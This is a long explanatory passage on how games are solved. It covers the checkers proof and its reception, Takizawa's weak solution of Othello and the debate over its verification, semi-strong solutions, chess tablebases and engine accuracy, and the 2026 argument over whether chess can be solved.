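The proof settles the standard starting position, which serious players seldom use because they find it dull. Tournaments choose the first three moves at random. Schaeffer and Lake counted 144 openings in use and treated each as a separate problem to solve. The 2007 proof needed only 19 three-move openings, and for most of these it showed only that Black cannot win. When the team announced the result, the University of Alberta's *News* (2007) page reported that the computers would keep running until they had solved the rest.

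The proof contains what each side needs in order to draw, but it may not show how to win after an opponent makes a losing mistake. Once ten or fewer pieces remain, the tables identify every winning move. Before that, the program has to rely on ordinary search, as it did in 1994.

Even a strong solution would not show which drawing move is hardest for the opponent to answer. Schaeffer and Lake therefore added a fourth grade, ultra-strong, to Allis's three. It requires a strong solution and a strategy that improves the chances of a better result than the game-theoretic value against an opponent who makes mistakes.

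Most programs score every draw as zero, but Chinook scored draws from a third of a man in its favour to a twelfth of a man against, depending on how hard they looked for the opponent. The maximum penalty was small so that Chinook would not give up a safe but poor draw for a losing move that happened to score better. Schaeffer and Lake report that this turned several drawn tournament games into wins.

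It is hard to see how anyone could complete an ultra-strong solution the way the team completed its proof, because the value of a position follows from the rules alone, while Schaeffer and Lake recognise that the best trap depends on who is playing. They also do not specify in their definition how much a strategy must improve the chances, or compared with what.

A perfect checkers program cannot lose a match, but it may not win one either. If it chose among drawing moves at random, it might score worse in a tournament than an imperfect program that was good at making people go wrong. To beat strong players, Chinook still needed the skills it had before the proof. This complicates the claim Schaeffer and colleagues made in their 2007 paper, where they held that a solution would settle for good whether computers are better at checkers than people, who all make mistakes.

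### How players and the press took the news

Checkers players were mostly unbothered. The Checker Maven's *Checkers Has Been Solved* (2007) praised the work as a monumental achievement and told readers, "Let's play checkers." The US national tournament went ahead the following week. Van den Herik doubted the result would help players much until someone turned it into rules a person could follow. Murray Campbell, a co-creator of Deep Blue, similarly said that the program can identify winning moves but "can't 'explain' what it knows".

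Schaeffer told the Associated Press (2007), which put "solved" in quotation marks, that "the world is not going to be revolutionized" by the result. *Science* named it one of the ten breakthroughs of the year. The New York Times included it in a list of the year's 70 most interesting, innovative and quirky ideas, and Schaeffer said in *Solving checkers a great idea* (2007) that he did not know which of the three his was. According to New Atlas, some commentators saw a significant advance in computer science and others saw a spoilsport.

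Many reports misstated the kind of solution. In the Scientific American podcast *Checkers Computer Can't Be Beat*, Mirsky (2007) said that the game had been "completely solved" and that the program could give the best move in any possible situation. In the summary above the transcript, the game is wrongly identified as chess. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007) described a file with full information on every legal position. Both reports describe a strong solution, which does not exist for checkers.

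The university may have encouraged the mistake. Its press release, *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007), described "sifting through 500 billion billion" positions, which is the number in the whole game and several million times the number the computers examined. Live Science's *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* instead understated the result. It called the result a weak solution, but explained this as a calculation that starts with ten pieces on the board instead of at the beginning of the game. Kenneth Chang's report for the New York Times, which the blog post *King it* (2007) quotes at length, was more careful and said the team had proved that its program could never lose.

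People on a computer-chess forum wondered why the news had attracted so little notice. In Mark's thread *OT: Checkers is solved!*, Terry McCracken predicted that if somebody solved chess, people would say IBM had already done it years earlier by beating a world champion.

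## Othello: beaten in 1997, weakly solved in 2023

In 1997 the program Logistello beat Takeshi Murakami, the world Othello champion, in all six games they played. Nobody knew then what the result of a perfect game would be. Hiroki Takizawa (2023) proved in *Othello is Solved* that it would be a draw.

Othello is a modern form of the Victorian game reversi. Players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an eight-by-eight board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the player turns over every disc it traps. A player who cannot do this passes. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins. The score is the difference in discs, with any empty squares going to the winner.

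### Logistello's six wins

Michael Buro, a computer scientist, began writing Logistello in 1992. The program scored positions by their patterns of discs, using more than a million weights that Buro fitted by linear regression. It also saved time with a technique Buro called ProbCut. In Othello, a quick, shallow search usually gives a similar score to a deep one, so when the shallow search scored a line of play well outside the range that mattered, Logistello dropped that line. ProbCut is right often enough to win games, but it is unsuitable for a proof, because a wrongly dropped line could contain the move that changes the result.

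The last match between a program and a reigning champion had been in 1980, when The Moor won one game out of six against Hiroshi Inoue. By 1997 few people doubted that programs were stronger than humans, and the 1997 match removed the remaining doubt. Buro retired Logistello the following year. In Schaeffer and Lake's terms, Othello was practically solved, on clearer evidence than Chinook's unfinished title match had provided for checkers.

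### A game that fills the board

Allis estimated that Othello has about 10<sup>28</sup> positions, roughly 20 million times as many as checkers. Takizawa estimates that there are 10<sup>58</sup> possible games, assuming a choice of ten moves at each of 58 turns.

The checkers team could stop each line of play at its ten-piece tables. Othello has no equivalent tables, because every move adds a disc, and a full board of 64 discs has up to 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, colourings. Searching each line to the end of the game is more practical. Othello is easier than checkers in that a game lasts at most 60 moves and a position can never repeat, so there are none of the draws by repetition that forced the checkers team to develop a new algorithm.

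### How the proof works

Takizawa worked at Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that lets employees spend a fifth of their time on their own projects, and used its supercomputer. The proof divides the game after the tenth and twenty-fourth moves.

| Empty squares | Task | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | List every position and estimate its value | 2,958,551 |
| 50 | Choose enough of them to settle the start | 2,587 |
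| 36 | Solve exactly | 1,505,367,525 |
| 36 or fewer | Search, in order to solve those | about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

The list of positions with 50 empty squares counts rotations and reflections of a position as one and leaves out positions where the player to move must pass. Takizawa ran Edax, a strong Othello program by Richard Delorme, on each position for ten seconds, which adds up to nearly a year of computing on a single core. Positions that looked close to a draw got more time.

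A second program then worked out which of these estimates a proof would need, assuming they were all right. It worked forward from the opening position. If the player to move was estimated to win, it kept only the best move. If the estimate was a draw or a loss, it kept every legal move, since the proof has to show that none of them wins. When two moves had equal scores, it chose the one leading to the position more common in a database of 61,549 games between human players. This left 2,587 of the estimated positions, fewer than one in a thousand. If all 2,587 estimates were right about who wins, the opening position had to be a draw.

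To check each estimate, the program played forward another 14 moves, to positions with 36 empty squares, again guessed their values, and selected the positions that a proof would need. Edax solved those exactly by searching to the end of the game. Some guesses were wrong, so the program stored the exact values, selected again, and sent Edax any new positions that the proof now required. It repeated this until the exact values alone were enough for a proof, and all 2,587 estimates were correct.

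Takuto Yamana (2024), in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (roughly, "Let's settle in black and white whether Othello has been solved"), suggests why the search was divided after ten moves and again with 36 moves left. Existing programs can search the last 36 moves exactly, though slowly. After only ten moves they can't search the rest of the game exactly, but their estimates are very accurate. In between, quick estimates were not reliable enough, so the program had to keep correcting them. Yamana also points out that guessing first and verifying later is an old method, called APHID, for dividing a search among many computers.

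Edax examined about a billion positions for each problem it solved. At the speed Takizawa reports, a single 3 GHz core would need roughly 28 seconds for an average problem and 1,300 years for all of them. Takizawa was not sure at first that the game was a draw, so the early searches also distinguished a two-disc margin, the smallest possible win, from larger ones. Those results would still have been usable if the opening position had turned out to be lost by two discs.

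The paper gives one perfect game in full. A player who departs from it at any point can get no more than a draw against Takizawa's program. Yamana writes that strong players were already almost certain that perfect play led to a draw. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who had co-written an Othello program in the 1980s, was surprised. In *Othello. Solved* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, he called it "quite a coincidence" that an asymmetric game with so many possible final scores should come out exactly even.

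### Positions that look decided

Takizawa grouped the positions with 36 empty squares by Edax's estimate of the score and added up the search each group required. Much of the search went into positions where one side already seemed clearly winning.

A proof has to answer every legal move the opponent could make. If the opponent has ten legal moves and only two of them hold the draw, eight of the proof's ten branches start from a mistake. Later mistakes make the positions even more lopsided. Two strong players would almost never reach most of these positions, but the proof has to show that each one is won, or at least not lost.

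A 2011 discussion on the economics website Econlib covered the idea of solving Othello by ending the analysis once one side was far enough ahead. A reader called SB7 objected that this would produce a strong player but not a "solution" of the kind checkers had.

The objection is right, because even a large estimated margin can be wrong. With 1.5 billion positions, an error rate of one in a million would leave about 1,500 false values in the proof. Takizawa found that some positions with a large expected margin took a long time to solve, and suspected that Edax's scoring formula makes systematic errors in positions that real games seldom reach. The estimates may therefore be least reliable in the positions that the shortcut would skip. Takizawa concludes that the exact search is necessary however large the estimated margin. The checkers team had used such estimates only to plan its work.

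Poor estimates also slow the search down, because Edax then tries moves in a worse order. It chooses the order by searching to a shallow depth, then deeper, and using each search to guide the next. Its settings suit matches at about ten seconds a move. Takizawa made two changes:

- To find out only who wins, Edax can ignore differences between large scores. In the original program the shallow searches ignored them too, and so could pass on a poor choice of first move. Takizawa made them consider the full range of scores, from −64 to +64.
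- The modified program disregards stored results from searches that were much too shallow when it decides which move to try first.

Both changes affect the order in which Edax tries moves. They can make it faster or slower but should not change the value it finds.

### The dispute over Edax

John Kominek made the most direct challenge to the proof on a computer-chess forum, in the thread *Othello is solved (weakly)*, started by ernest (2023). The paper describes the first change as disabling "aspiration search". Kominek took this to be a form of selective pruning, which drops moves based on a guess, and was not convinced that Takizawa had turned it off. If Edax had skipped moves this way, the proof would fail, and Kominek expected reviewers to ask about it.

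Delorme, who wrote Edax, replied that aspiration search is not selective pruning. It narrows the range of scores that a search has to tell apart, and ordinary Edax already turns ProbCut off when it solves a position. Delorme had tested Edax on thousands of positions from recorded games and was "pretty sure" that its endgame solver was correct. After reading Takizawa's code, Delorme approved the change and found that it cut the time for 37 positions from 69.4 seconds to 68.2. Another member, syzygy, doubted that Takizawa had tested the speed-up on enough positions, but a slower search would have reached the same result.

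Delorme's reply resolves Kominek's objection, because the paper's wording was misleading but the code was sound. Edax could still have a bug elsewhere. Delorme tested positions from real games, while much of the proof concerns positions that real games rarely reach. The tests are weaker evidence for those rarer positions, though there is no particular reason to expect the search to fail on them, since an exact search applies the same rules to both.

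Takizawa considers the result "nearly indisputable". Almost all the calculations ran on machines whose memory detects and corrects errors, and Takizawa thinks a stray fault would be very unlikely to change the result. Schaeffer's team made the same argument for checkers. In both cases, the argument gives less assurance about programming mistakes.

Anyone can check individual values, because the code, the modified version of Edax and the raw results are public. Checking a random sample of 10,000 problems would take about three days on one core. If every value in the sample were right, that would be good evidence that fewer than one in 3,000 was wrong overall. That could still leave several hundred thousand errors among the 1.5 billion values. A complete recheck would take about as much computation as the original, and it should use a different program, because running Edax again would repeat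 any mistake in Edax.

Fortnow and Yamana both wrote soon after the announcement that nobody had yet repeated the work. When Anger, in *The Game of Othello is Solved*, posted the paper on the same forum about two years later, another member asked what was new, and nobody mentioned an independent check. Some later research could make such a check easier. Yamana (2023), in *Parallel Game Tree Search for Complete Analysis of 8x8 Othello*, reports running endgame searches on graphics processors, which solved positions with five empty squares 5.9 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The advantage disappeared at about 13 empty squares, so positions with 36 would require using both kinds of processor together.

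### Just above the bar

Even if every value is right, Othello counts as weakly solved only if a program can use the solution with reasonable resources. Takizawa's program looks up its moves in a table until 36 squares are empty. After that, Edax has to search to the end of the game during play.

An average position takes less than a minute to search, but some take far longer, especially those close to the border between a win, a draw and a loss. Takizawa acknowledges that the result is "just above the criteria" for a weak solution, and relies partly on personal computers continuing to improve. The comparable searches in checkers take about two minutes each. Takizawa's program meets Allis's standard of several minutes a move in most positions, but whether it does so in the hardest ones depends on the computer.

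This weakness is easier to fix than a gap in the proof would be. Takizawa could have stored moves for the difficult positions beyond the twenty-fourth move, but skipped this to announce the result sooner.

As with checkers, a weak solution means that the program will never lose but may not win after the opponent blunders. Jouni Uski objected to such distinctions on the chess forum, writing, "Either it's solved or not." Fortnow, who explained the difference between weak and strong solutions, wrote, "Weakly solving is strong enough for me." The difference matters little to human players because nobody could memorise either kind of solution. Yamana does not expect the result to change how people play.

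### Semi-strong solutions

Takizawa proposed the semi-strong grade in the Othello paper and defined it precisely in a later one. A game is semi-strongly solved when the exact value is known for every position that can arise while at least one player plays perfectly from the start, whatever the other does. The perfect player's move must also be known wherever it is that player's turn. The solution has to work whichever side plays perfectly, so the same program can play either colour.

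If several moves are equally good, a fixed rule chooses one of them, and this affects which positions the solution covers. In the game with seven counters, for example, both moves from six counters lose, so both count as perfect. Suppose the rule is to take two whenever every move loses. A second player who follows it always answers six by leaving four. The first player therefore faces five counters only if the second player is playing freely, and a perfect first player then takes two. The second player would face four counters only if both sides departed from the prescribed moves, so a semi-strong solution under this rule omits that position. It covers 13 of the 14 positions, compared with 8 in the weak solution. If the rule is to take one instead, the semi-strong solution covers all 14.

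In a drawn game such as Othello, a player with a semi-strong solution can always win after the opponent makes a losing mistake. If the solution records scores, the player can also win by the largest margin that perfect defence allows. The solution offers no guarantee in a position from the middle of somebody else's game, where both sides may already have made mistakes.

Computing such a solution requires a change to alpha-beta search. Takizawa's version cuts the search short only in positions that the solution does not have to cover. In all other positions it finds the exact value, and on the free player's turns it examines every legal move. Under ideal conditions, it visits at most about d times as many positions as a search for a weak solution, where d is the length of the game in moves.

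Takizawa tested the method on Othello with a six-by-six board, using a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory, and on Connect Four.

| Positions | Weak | Semi-strong | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 Othello | 1,339,211,721 | 42,987,234,221 | more than 4,473,922,545,824 |
| Connect Four | 96,450,672 | 499,443,974 | 4,531,985,219,092 |

On the small Othello board, the semi-strong search covered 32.1 times as many positions as the weak one, close to the 32 moves in the longest possible game. These counts leave out the searching the program did to decide which move to try first, so they understate the total work. Takizawa also tried to list every position the rules allow, as a strong solution would require, but ran out of storage at 25 discs out of 36. An earlier Japanese workshop paper reported a strong solution for this board, computed on volunteers' machines, but Takizawa found no published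 data to check it against.

Most of the 43 billion positions serve only to show that the answers are right. A program that plays from the solution needs 97,252,321 of them, or 0.23 per cent. The weak search visited more than that because it also had to check many positions to justify its result.

For Connect Four, the semi-strong solution was 9,074 times smaller than the strong one and only about five times larger than the weak one. After the first disc, the weak solution contains one position and the semi-strong solution contains all seven, because the first player might be the one playing freely. These figures are close to a best case, because Takizawa again used the known values to put the best move first.

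Nobody has semi-strongly solved Othello on the full board. If doing so took 5 to 60 times as much searching as the 2023 proof, a single core would need very roughly 7,000 to 80,000 years. The lower multiple comes from Connect Four and the higher from the length of a game.

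## Chess: beyond human reach but not solved

Nobody has proved what the result of a perfect game of chess would be, although computers have been beating the best human players since 1997. Almost half a century earlier, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had treated perfect play and skilful play as separate problems and chosen to work on skilful play.

### Shannon's choice

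In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) called a machine that plays perfect chess "quite impractical" and one that merely follows the rules "trivial". He aimed instead for play "comparable to that of a good human player".

Perfect play needs an exact rule for scoring each position as won, drawn or lost. Some games have one, such as Nim, where players remove matches from piles. A player writes the size of each pile in binary, one above the other. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move is in a lost position; otherwise, that player can win. Engineers had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly, but Shannon thought chess would probably never have such a rule, because its own rules are so arbitrary and complicated. If two chess players did have one, they would know the result before the first move, and would either agree to a draw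 or one of them would resign.

An approximate score is enough for skilful play. Shannon's example gives nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and for the number of moves available. The computer looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, as Samuel's checkers program later did. The scores vary continuously because a fallible player may find an advantage easy or hard to convert into a win, whereas for a perfect player the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate on the next move.

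According to Shannon, Edgar Allan Poe confused the two aims in an essay about a touring chess "automaton". Poe argued that the machine must have a person inside because it sometimes lost. There was a person inside, but Poe assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally.

### Counting games and counting positions

To show that perfect play was out of reach, Shannon estimated the number of possible games. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 pairs of moves, which gives 1,000<sup>40</sup>, or 10<sup>120</sup>, lines of play. (Allis later put the figure at 10<sup>123</sup>.) Shannon wrote that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need over 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move, but the arithmetic actually gives about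 10<sup>106</sup> years.

Shannon also considered a dictionary that lists the correct move for every position, and estimated that it would need about 10<sup>43</sup> entries. This is the number of ways to place all 32 pieces on the 64 squares. The count includes many impossible arrangements and leaves out every position that follows a capture or a pawn promotion.

A better estimate, from John Tromp's *John's Chess Playground*, is about 4.8 × 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions. Tromp, who also worked on the strong solution of Connect Four, drew positions at random from a larger set because there are too many legal ones to list. He and his helpers determined whether each was legal by finding a game that leads to it or proving that no game does, as he explains in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44*. In a forum post in *On the number of chess positions*, johntromp reports 56,011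 legal positions in one sample of a million, which gives a margin of error of under one per cent.

Very few of these positions resemble those in real games. Gourion, a mathematician at Avignon University, showed that fewer than 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> legal positions can arise without promotion. So all but about one in several million contain promoted pieces, often several.

An exhaustive search that stored no results would have to follow every possible game. A strong solution would need one entry for each position, and the number of positions is smaller than the number of games by a factor of about 10<sup>75</sup>. A weak solution could be far smaller than a strong one.

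The count of positions also depends on what a position includes. Hamkins (2025), in *Tactics versus strategies*, asks how much information a chess player needs besides the arrangement of the pieces. The right to castle depends on whether the king has moved. A player can claim a draw when the same position has occurred three times, or after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Tromp's figure accounts for castling rights but not for repetitions or the fifty-move count, so a strong solution under full tournament rules would have to cover more cases.

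### Beating the champion

Deep Blue's second match against Kasparov ended in New York on 11 May 1997. Kasparov resigned the sixth game after nineteen moves and lost the match 3½ to 2½ (Wright, 2026, *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*). Deep Blue won two games, Kasparov won one, and three were draws.

The machine was a much faster and more refined version of Shannon's design. It ran alpha-beta search on 480 purpose-built chips that together examined more than 100 million positions a second. It usually searched about twelve plies ahead and went further in forcing lines, such as series of checks and captures. It scored the position at the end of each line using a formula with thousands of terms. It also had a library of openings and exact tables for some simple endings. Outside those endings its scores were estimates, so its match win did not establish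 whether perfect play leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw.

It did not prove much about playing strength either. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before, and a one-game margin in a six-game match could easily have gone the other way. The case for calling chess practically solved, in Schaeffer and Lake's sense, rests on what has happened since. Space Daily's *The total number of possible chess games is so large* (2026) states that chess programs, known as engines, can defeat any grandmaster who has ever lived, from any opening position. Nobody can test that claim against past grandmasters, but no living grandmaster disputes the general point. Rating lists put the best engines hundreds of points above any human. The exact gap is uncertain because engines earn those ratings against one another, and top players no longer meet them in serious matches on equal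 terms.

### Endings with seven pieces, and some with eight

The solved part of chess is at the end of the game. Shannon mentions a 1914 machine by the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo that played a king and rook against a lone king and forced mate whatever its opponent did. A short set of rules is enough for that ending.

Endgame tablebases now give the exact value of every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man made the first free set, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. They used retrograde analysis, as the checkers team did. Some results are beyond human understanding. In one seven-piece position, the winning side needs 549 moves to force mate, if the players ignore the fifty-move rule.

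There are 4.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> distinct legal positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> with eight, about ninety times as many. To work out an ending with pawns, a program also needs the values of all the endings that can follow a promotion, including promotions to a rook, bishop or knight. For example, the eight-piece ending with a rook and three pawns against a rook and one pawn requires the values of 175 other endings.

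Marc Bourzutschky found a large group of eight-piece endings that avoids most of this work. In February 2026 the free chess site Lichess put tables for them online, with help from Niklas Fiekas. Lichess' *Op1* explains that every position in the group has at least one white pawn and one black pawn facing each other on the same file. Neither can get past the other to promote without a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position whose value is already known. If a different pawn promotes, the facing pair is still there, so the new position belongs to the same group.

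The group contains only 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach, because a game starts with eight pairs of facing pawns and at least one pair often survives. The tables take up 63 tebibytes. Neither Bourzutschky in the United States nor Fiekas in Europe had fibre internet at home, so they sent the data across the Atlantic on three hard drives.

One position in the new tables comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to show convincingly that Black had only one drawing move, bishop to the corner of the board, which anyone can now look up. Lichess says full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon", though tables already exist for some nine-piece endings with two facing pairs.

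The seven-piece endings make up very roughly one in 10<sup>30</sup> of the legal positions in chess. In checkers, the ten-piece tables covered one position in 13 million, and compulsory captures kept leading the search towards them. A chess player can decline to capture, so a search from the opening may go on for a very long time without reaching a seven-piece ending.

Perfect knowledge of endings also adds very little to an engine's results. In the computer-chess forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, a member reported 50,000 fast games between Stockfish, one of the two leading engines, and a copy of it that could consult six-piece tables. The copy won 13,853 games and lost 13,671, a difference small enough to be chance.

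### Smaller and stranger kinds of chess

Several chess variants do have weak solutions. In losing chess, also called antichess, players must capture when they can, and the first to get rid of all their pieces wins. Mark Watkins, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, spent years showing that White can force a win by first moving the pawn in front of the king one square. By 2014 he had proved the win against 18 of Black's 20 replies. Watkins reported in *Losing Chess* that he completed the proof in 2016 by finishing the last two.

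Compulsory capture made losing chess much easier to solve than chess. The number of positions does not explain the difference, since both games use the same board and pieces. A player can often leave the opponent only one legal reply, much as White did in most of the checkers openings, and proof-number search works well in games like this. The proof trees fit into 4.5 gigabytes, according to *Antichess solution server* (niklasf, 2016).

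Watkins had to repair the proof after publishing it. A notice on the project's web page, *Losing Chess*, reports that five of the endgame tables behind it were wrong and that the errors affected nearly every file. White still won after the corrections, and a more recent calculation, described in *Antichess*, found that White can win in fewer than 80 moves even under the fifty-move rule. But the episode shows how errors in one table can spread through a computer proof. The arguments that errors in the checkers and Othello proofs would probably not matter were about isolated faults, unlike these.

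Gardner's minichess, named after the writer Martin Gardner, is a chess variant on a five-by-five board with about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> legal positions, roughly a fiftieth as many as checkers. Mhalla and Prost (2013), in *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved*, proved that it is a draw by giving one strategy for White and one for Black, each of which avoids losing against any play. Both are short enough for a person to check by hand. The checkers proof needed a search of about 10<sup>14</sup> positions, so the size of a game is a poor guide to the size of its proof.

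Other work solves single positions. *Los Alamos chess game 2 (after P-K3) is solved* examines a 1956 game, played on a reduced board, between the Princeton mathematician Martin Kruskal and the MANIAC I computer. It shows that Black could have forced a win in 21 moves from an early position.

### How far engines are from perfect play

Nobody can count an engine's mistakes in the opening, because nobody knows for certain which moves are mistakes. Tablebases do show this for endings, and Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used them in *On the Road to Perfection?* to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Leela's neural network gives each legal move a probability and predicts the result of the game. A search then tries out promising moves and uses the network's predictions for the resulting positions to correct the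 initial estimates.

The researchers took nine kinds of ending with three or four pieces and tested every position in which the player to move could still spoil the result. The four-piece endings contained 20.6 million positions. A move by Leela counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but a slow win counted as correct. The researchers compared an early network, 60 updates after random play, with the strongest network in the same series up to May 2021. They tested each network both on its first choice alone and with a search of 400 simulations per move.

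| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

With search, the strong network made no mistakes in the three-piece endings and erred in about one in 29,000 positions in the four-piece endings. More than half of these errors came in positions with a king and pawn on each side. In one example, two king moves won and a third only drew. The network ranked the drawing move first, and the search switched to a winning move only after about 12,000 simulations.

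In a tournament Leela would search far more than 400 simulations, so it would make fewer mistakes in these endings. But these are the simplest endings in which the test found any mistakes, and positions with 20 or 30 pieces are presumably much harder. Haque and colleagues point to a more general sign, which is that the best engines still get different results when they play themselves. If both sides played perfectly, every game would have the same result, so the engines must still be making mistakes.

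*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023), a follow-up study, added Stockfish and some five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.5 per cent of winning positions and 1.7 per cent of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.3 and 1.1 per cent. Both engines did worst in the rare positions where a queen can only draw against a rook. Stockfish chose a losing move in 9.6 per cent of these and Leela in 4.6 per cent. Testing without search puts Stockfish at a disadvantage, because its small network is designed to run very fast inside a deep search. With a search of 400 positions, both engines made far fewer mistakes and the gap between them narrowed.

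These tests look at one move at a time, but a weak solution has to hold up over whole games. Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling (2021) tested that directly in *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games*. They used a version of Chinese checkers with three pieces a side on a four-by-four grid. An exhaustive calculation had already shown that the first player wins and given the value of all 309,452 legal positions. They trained an AlphaZero-type program by self-play, then had it play first against every possible sequence of replies.

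| Rounds of training | Lines won by the first player |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| 10 | 95.5% |
| 20 | 98.0% |
| 30 | 97.5% |
| 40 | 97.6% |

The program came close to a weak solution and then stopped improving. Yet by the twelfth round of training, the first player was winning every game in self-play, so anyone watching only those games would have thought the program played perfectly.

Ahmad and colleagues wonder whether the failures matter, since they may all occur after poor play by the opponent, which the program had not learned to expect. But the second player in this game starts in a lost position, so all its replies have the same value until the first player makes a mistake. The program therefore made the first mistake in each failed line, against technically perfect play.

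They also describe the program as having solved the game in the ultra-weak sense, because its games against itself ended with the right result. This is looser than Allis's definition, which requires a proof. The researchers knew that the result was right only because a separate program had already solved the game, which no program has done for chess.

### Probably a draw

Shannon thought master games suggested that chess is a draw. Hamkins (2025), in *The fundamental theorem of finite games*, agrees that this is the most likely answer and notes that about half of top-level championship games are drawn. Draws seem even more common in correspondence chess, where players have days to think and can usually consult engines. *Chess is solved*, a forum member's draft paper, states that all high-level correspondence games are now draws, though it gives no figures. If either side had a forced win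 that was reasonably easy to find, somebody would probably have found it.

The share of drawn games is weaker evidence than it looks. Gardner's five-by-five chess is a proven draw, but in the correspondence games that Mhalla and Prost report, White won 40 per cent, Black won 28 per cent and only 32 per cent were draws. A good player guessing the value from those results might well have picked a win for White. Results between fallible players depend on how easy the game is to play as well as on its value.

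Draws have become more common as chess play has improved, which strengthens the case that perfect play leads to a draw. But players and engines might all be missing something too many moves ahead to find, as Chinook did in its 1990 game against Tinsley. A forced win from the starting position could be even longer than the 549-move win in the seven-piece tables, and no engine's estimate would reveal it.

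The draft *Chess is solved* claims an ultra-weak solution based on logical reasoning about the game tree and supported by practical results from computer chess. Such results can make it increasingly likely that perfect play ends in a draw, but they cannot replace an answer to every possible move.

In a form of chess that Shannon imagined, where players may pass, White can always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position with the colours reversed, so Black has no winning move either. The argument is closely related to Nash's proof for Hex, but it fails in ordinary chess because a player must move even when every move does harm. Nobody has ruled out a forced win for Black in ordinary chess.

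### "Fully solved like checkers"

In September 2026 Elon Musk and the website Chess.com argued in public about whether anyone could ever solve chess. On 3 September, Musk replied to a post about the number of possible chess games, writing that the number of moves that are "not utterly stupid" is tiny and that "chess will be fully solved one day". Chess.com's account replied, "Skill issue." Musk then predicted that chess would be "fully solved like checkers". According to Raw Story's *Elon Musk humiliated in public spat with world's biggest chess website* (2026), Chess.com answered that possible games outnumber the atoms in the observable universe by about 40 orders of magnitude, and added, "To solve chess, you'd have to map them all." Musk replied that there are about 40 orders of magnitude fewer legal positions than atoms.

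Gomez (2026), in *Chess Website Humiliates Elon Musk on X*, pointed out that Chess.com was counting games and Musk was counting positions. Chess.com's figure is right if the universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms and chess has Shannon's 10<sup>120</sup> games. Musk's is a little off, because the number of positions, 4.8 × 10<sup>44</sup>, is about 35 orders of magnitude below the number of atoms.

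Chess.com was wrong that a solution requires mapping every possible game. Takizawa solved Othello without doing so, and Nash determined which player wins Hex without following any games. Even a strong solution of chess would list positions, not games. Raw Story repeated the mistake when it argued that solving chess is physically impossible because a computer that stored one game on each atom would run out of atoms in the universe. Storing one position on each atom would be absurd as engineering, but the universe has enough atoms for it. In silicon, the whole table would weigh about one three-thousandth as much as the Moon.

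Musk was right that most chess moves are bad, and engines owe much of their strength to discarding them quickly. Dornbusch (2026) accepts this in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »* but objects that "solved" has a precise meaning. A proof must still include a reply to every bad move the opponent could make.

Take Shannon's figures of 30 legal moves in each position and 80 plies in a game, and suppose that only three of the 30 moves are sensible. There are then 3<sup>80</sup>, or about 10<sup>38</sup>, sensible games. A proof that White can avoid losing needs one move at each of White's 40 turns and all 30 at each of Black's, which makes 30<sup>40</sup>, or about 10<sup>59</sup>, lines. An analysis of sensible games alone would leave out almost the whole proof. Many of the lines pass through the same positions, so a program that stored its results would have less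 to do, but it would still have to answer Black's foolish moves.

Some of those replies would take little work to answer. If Black gives away a queen, a proof of a draw only has to show that White does not lose, not that White wins. But it still has to show this, and in Othello lopsided positions took up a large part of the search.

Checkers is also an awkward model for a "fully" solved game, because it is only weakly solved. A weak solution of chess would be much harder to compute. In the forum thread on Tromp's estimate, one poster guesses that the smallest proof would contain about 4.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> positions, twice the square root of the number of legal ones. The poster calls this very rough and warns that no search could always guess the best move first. The same formula gives about 4.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> positions for checkers and 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> for Othello, and the searches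 that solved them were roughly 2,000 and 7,500 times larger. If chess followed the same pattern, the search would cover something like 10<sup>26</sup> positions. A million processor cores, each as fast as those used in the Othello proof, would take about 90,000 years. This extrapolates from only two games, so the search for chess could be smaller or larger.

Musk expected a superintelligent AI to find ways to "solve and compress" chess that humans could not comprehend. Landymore (2026) objected in *Elon Musk Is Insisting He Knows More About Chess Than Chess.com* that nobody knows whether such an AI is possible. Compressing a game is a reasonable idea, since Nim reduces to a line of binary arithmetic and Gardner's chess to a proof on paper. But Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that any method for playing chess perfectly on boards of every size must take time that grows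 exponentially with the size of the board. Their theorem does not apply to a single eight-by-eight board, for which a short proof may or may not exist.

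## Go: superhuman programs that can still be beaten

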